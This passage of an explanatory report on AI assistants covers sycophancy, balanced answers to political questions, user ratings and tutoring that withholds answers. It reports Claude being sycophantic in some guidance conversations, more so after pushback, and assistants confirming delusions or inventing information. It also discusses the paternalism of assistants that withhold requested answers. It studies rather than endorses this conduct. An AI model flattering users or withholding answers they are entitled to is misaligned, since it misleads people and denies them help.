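But the experiments compared two extremes. Neither chatbot set out both people's perspectives and left the user to judge, so the ratings do not show how people would react to an answer with several viewpoints. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot for comparison, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live conversations, nobody had established who was at fault, so the critical chatbot may have persuaded some people to apologise when they had done nothing wrong.

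People also rated a chatbot that called their behaviour unjustified only about half a point lower for quality than one that defended it.

### What a balanced answer costs

Stray and colleagues tested reactions to balanced answers on a much larger scale. Their dataset, PARETO, contains ratings from 7,434 Americans on 20 political issues. Each person gave their position on four of the issues and read one AI answer about each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated their agreement with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response".

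Stray and colleagues define a politically neutral answer as one that reaches *maximum equal approval*. For a question *x* and an answer *y*, let *s*₁(*x*, *y*) and *s*₂(*x*, *y*) be the average approval from each of the two sides. An answer is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other answer could raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is the one on this frontier with the smallest approval gap, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|.

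This study compared eight answers to each question. Five came from different models given minimal instructions. GPT 5.4 wrote the other three: two argued for opposite sides, and one gave each side a paragraph. The table shows average approval across the issues, where 0 means "strongly disagree", 0.5 is neutral, 0.75 means "agree" and 1 means "strongly agree".

| Answer | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side |
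|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, minimal instructions | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal instructions | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT 5.4, minimal instructions | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, minimal instructions | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, minimal instructions | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Grok's answers have as small a gap as the balanced answers, but they are not on the frontier because both sides liked the balanced answers more. When Stray and colleagues applied the definition to each issue separately, the balanced answer won on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other type won on more than three.

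People's approval of the balanced answer was on average 0.06 (about 8%) lower than their approval of an answer that took their side, which is roughly a quarter of the distance between neutral and agreeing. Ratings of fairness fell by no more than 2%, so people seem to recognise that a balanced answer is fair even if they would have enjoyed a partisan one slightly more.

Approval fell much more on some issues, by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Because both sides got the same amount of space, Stray and colleagues attribute these falls to people objecting to any mention of the other side. But people may also have thought their own side's case was weak, since two paragraphs of equal length can differ in quality. Some people clearly did object to balance itself, including one who wrote of school vouchers, "There are not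 two sides of this coin".

These results are encouraging for developers who want to present several viewpoints, but participants were reading answers to somebody else's question and never had to choose between a balanced assistant and one that agreed with them. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people more often chose chatbots that agreed with them. People who approved of an answer in PARETO tended to say they would use the AI again, but they may not do so when they can easily switch to another.

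Stray and colleagues also had a language model sort the reasons people gave for liking an answer. Among those who liked a balanced answer, 88% mentioned its respectful or neutral tone and 66% mentioned its balance. Only 9% said it had introduced a new perspective, and 7% said it had encouraged them to think for themselves. Most seem to have valued these answers for being fair and polite, though people don't list every benefit in a short comment.

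### What people ask for in real conversations

Usage records show how people choose to use assistants when researchers aren't assigning the tasks. The Decoder describes a 2025 Anthropic study of 574,740 academic conversations that university students had with Claude over 18 days. In 47% of them, students sought an answer or a finished piece of work with little back-and-forth.

Anthropic's study of university students divided conversations by whether they were direct or collaborative and by whether the student wanted to solve a problem or produce something. Each of the four combinations made up 23% to 29% of the total. About half of the conversations were therefore direct, but the students in them were not necessarily cheating or avoiding thought. *Anthropic on how university students are using generative AI* (2025) quotes the company's caveat that many direct requests serve legitimate learning,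 and a student who asks for a clear explanation may study it carefully.

Tulane's *How Students Actually Use AI, When No One Is Watching* reports that about 39% of students' conversations with AI involved creating or improving content and 34% involved technical explanations or problem-solving. Computer science students accounted for nearly 39% of the users but only about 5% of American students, so the figures may not apply to students in general.

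Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in about 6% of conversations with Claude, users asked what they should do in their own lives. Health, careers, relationships and personal finance made up 76% of these conversations. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships. It was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back (18% compared with 9%), which they did most often on relationships. An assistant may therefore start by mentioning the other person's side and drop it once the user objects.

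Unlike these two studies, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked at how users rated the replies. It covered conversations with the potential to disempower users by distorting their beliefs, replacing their own value judgements or leading them to act against their values. On its scale for value judgements, the safest level describes an assistant that helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives. At the severe end, users hand over their moral judgement to the AI.

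Severe cases were rare in a sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025. The most common kind, in which the AI confirmed delusions or invented information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

Users gave a thumbs-up to moderate and severe cases more often than the baseline rate. These records contain no closer evidence of how people rate an AI that decides for them. However, only some users leave ratings, and the subject of the conversation may explain part of the difference. For example, a programmer whose code fails has a reason to click thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may want to defer to an AI.

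Some users who sent messages Claude had written for them later came back with regrets, saying that the words hadn't sounded like them or that they should have trusted their own intuition. A rating given when the message was ready to send would not reflect that regret.

Users do not always want the AI to take over. Anthropic (2026) let outside researchers study Claude conversations from spring 2026. A Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of the conversations and usually adapted what Claude produced. After friction, such as a misunderstood request, people often clarified what they wanted and got a better result. An Oxford group found that people tended to push back when Claude disagreed or refused, and to seem satisfied when it simply helped. People may benefit from some friction without enjoying it, but these findings are only correlations.

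### Ways to make questioning more acceptable

The simplest way for developers to reduce the conflict between what users like and what helps them is to offer questioning as a mode that users can switch on, as OpenAI does with study mode. This respects people's choices, and those who choose questions are less likely to resent them. But it may mostly reach people who would have made an effort anyway. Pupils in Tennessee rarely used Khanmigo even when it was next to their exercises, so an optional mode may do little for those who most need it.

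An assistant could also wait until the user has made an attempt, as the fence tutor did. Someone who has just made a mistake has a reason to want help, and the tutor can ask about that mistake instead of starting with broad questions. For advice, an assistant could ask which option the user is leaning towards and why. Asking for an attempt first would help less when users don't know enough to start. In the meal-choice experiment, answering first also did little to protect people from the AI's mistakes.

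Another option is to give the answer when the user asks for it, so that people don't get stuck in a series of questions they can't answer. In the British trial of LearnLM, supervising teachers often cut the model's questions short for that reason. But students may ask immediately, as many did with the unrestricted chatbot in Turkey. A compromise would be to require one attempt, give the answer on request, and then set a new problem.

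Developers could also collect ratings later, instead of asking people to judge each reply before they know whether it will help. Suppose users rate an immediate answer 4.5 out of 5 straight away but 3.5 a month later, while they rate a session of questions 3.9 at first and 4.2 later. A developer could combine the ratings as

reward = (1 − *w*) × immediate rating + *w* × later rating

With these invented figures, the questions would get a higher reward than the immediate answer if *w* were above 0.46. With *w* = 0, as in ordinary preference training, the immediate answer's reward would be 0.6 points higher.

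Later ratings make the most sense for advice, because users can find out how a decision turned out. Anthropic suggests interviewing people after Claude has given them guidance. But many users would not reply, and a month is a long time to wait for data when developers release new models so often. People may also still misjudge their own learning. After using Rani and colleagues' fact-checking chatbot for a month, some people thought it was teaching them, although the group had got no better at spotting fakes. For a tutor, testing users later without AI would be a better measure than asking their opinion.

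Developers could also rely less on users' ratings. To reduce flattery in relationship advice, Anthropic had Claude write two replies to invented conversations and had another copy grade them against the company's constitution. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice, though Anthropic cannot say how much of the improvement came from this training. AI graders can also share users' bias. Sharma and colleagues found that a model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

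### Whether withholding an answer is paternalistic

Paternalism means overriding a person's wishes for their own good. Mill wanted people to hear their opinions challenged, but he also argued in *On Liberty* that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to compel them. An assistant that withholds an answer puts the developer's idea of what is good for users ahead of what they asked for, though it does not compel them, since they can open another chatbot.

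The best argument for withholding answers is that it can serve users' longer-term aims. A student who asks for a solution probably also wants to pass an exam without AI, and students in the Turkish trial who could get solutions on request did worse on the exam.

This defence works only if the developer knows what the user wants and has good evidence that questions will help them get it. The evidence is mixed even for students, and questions usually take extra time. An adult with one loan to repay may not want to get better at comparing loans, and imposing a lesson on them would take up their time with no clear benefit.

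Sharma and colleagues consider the loss of a skill disempowering only when people need that skill to see their situation accurately, work out what they value or act on those values. Someone who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars can still get where they want to go. Similarly, forgetting how to calculate interest may be harmless, but losing the ability to notice bad financial advice is harmful.

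People's wishes can also conflict over time. A student may decide in September that an assistant should never give them the answer, then want it badly the night before a deadline. If they can undo the setting with one click, it will do little to stop them. A setting that took a day to change would be more effective, but could leave the student stuck when they had a good reason to change their mind. Letting students choose how hard the setting is to undo would avoid some of this problem. A school can reasonably make that choice for a 13-year-old in a lesson, but a developer has less justification for making it for an adult.

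Presenting several viewpoints raises the same issue to a lesser degree, because a user who asks for a recommendation and gets three positions has not received what they asked for. Of the people in PARETO who liked an answer from a model with minimal instructions, 20% praised it for taking a reasoned stance. An assistant can often present several positions and still make a recommendation by saying which one best fits the priorities the user has mentioned. For example, if someone choosing between repaying a loan and investing in a share fund says they would lose sleep if the fund fell, the assistant can recommend repaying the loan without deciding for them how much risk to accept.

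### Why the cost differs between people and tasks

Whether answering an assistant's questions is worth the time depends partly on whether the user will need the skill again. For example, if answering questions took six minutes longer than reading an answer but saved two minutes on each similar problem afterwards, the user would recover the extra time after three more problems. A student with a term of exercises ahead would soon reach that point, but someone making a single decision never would. People who face an exam without AI also have more reason to learn the skill than people who will always have an assistant available.

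Experiments may also understate how much people dislike being asked questions. Participants have set aside the time and usually have no other source of answers during the session. Someone trying to finish work at 11 p.m. is less patient and can get answers elsewhere. This could explain why a tutor that seems pleasant in an experiment goes unused in a classroom.

People also differ in how they react to disagreement. In LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, MIT researchers describe ongoing experiments to find out whether the best level of agreement varies from one user to another. They distinguish answers that move towards the user's belief from those that merely sound encouraging. A nervous new employee might benefit from encouragement, while an experienced manager might want only the facts.

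An assistant can encourage users without changing its answer, and Cheng and colleagues' first experiment gives some reason to think that a warm style can make criticism more acceptable. When the replies had a neutral, machine-like style, people trusted the integrity of the flattering reply more than that of the non-flattering one, by 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 7. The estimates imply a gap of only about 0.04 points when both replies were warm. Warmth did not significantly change how much the replies affected people's judgement of who was right. A developer could therefore make a tutor or adviser friendlier without making it agree more, although people still rated the flattering replies higher in quality.
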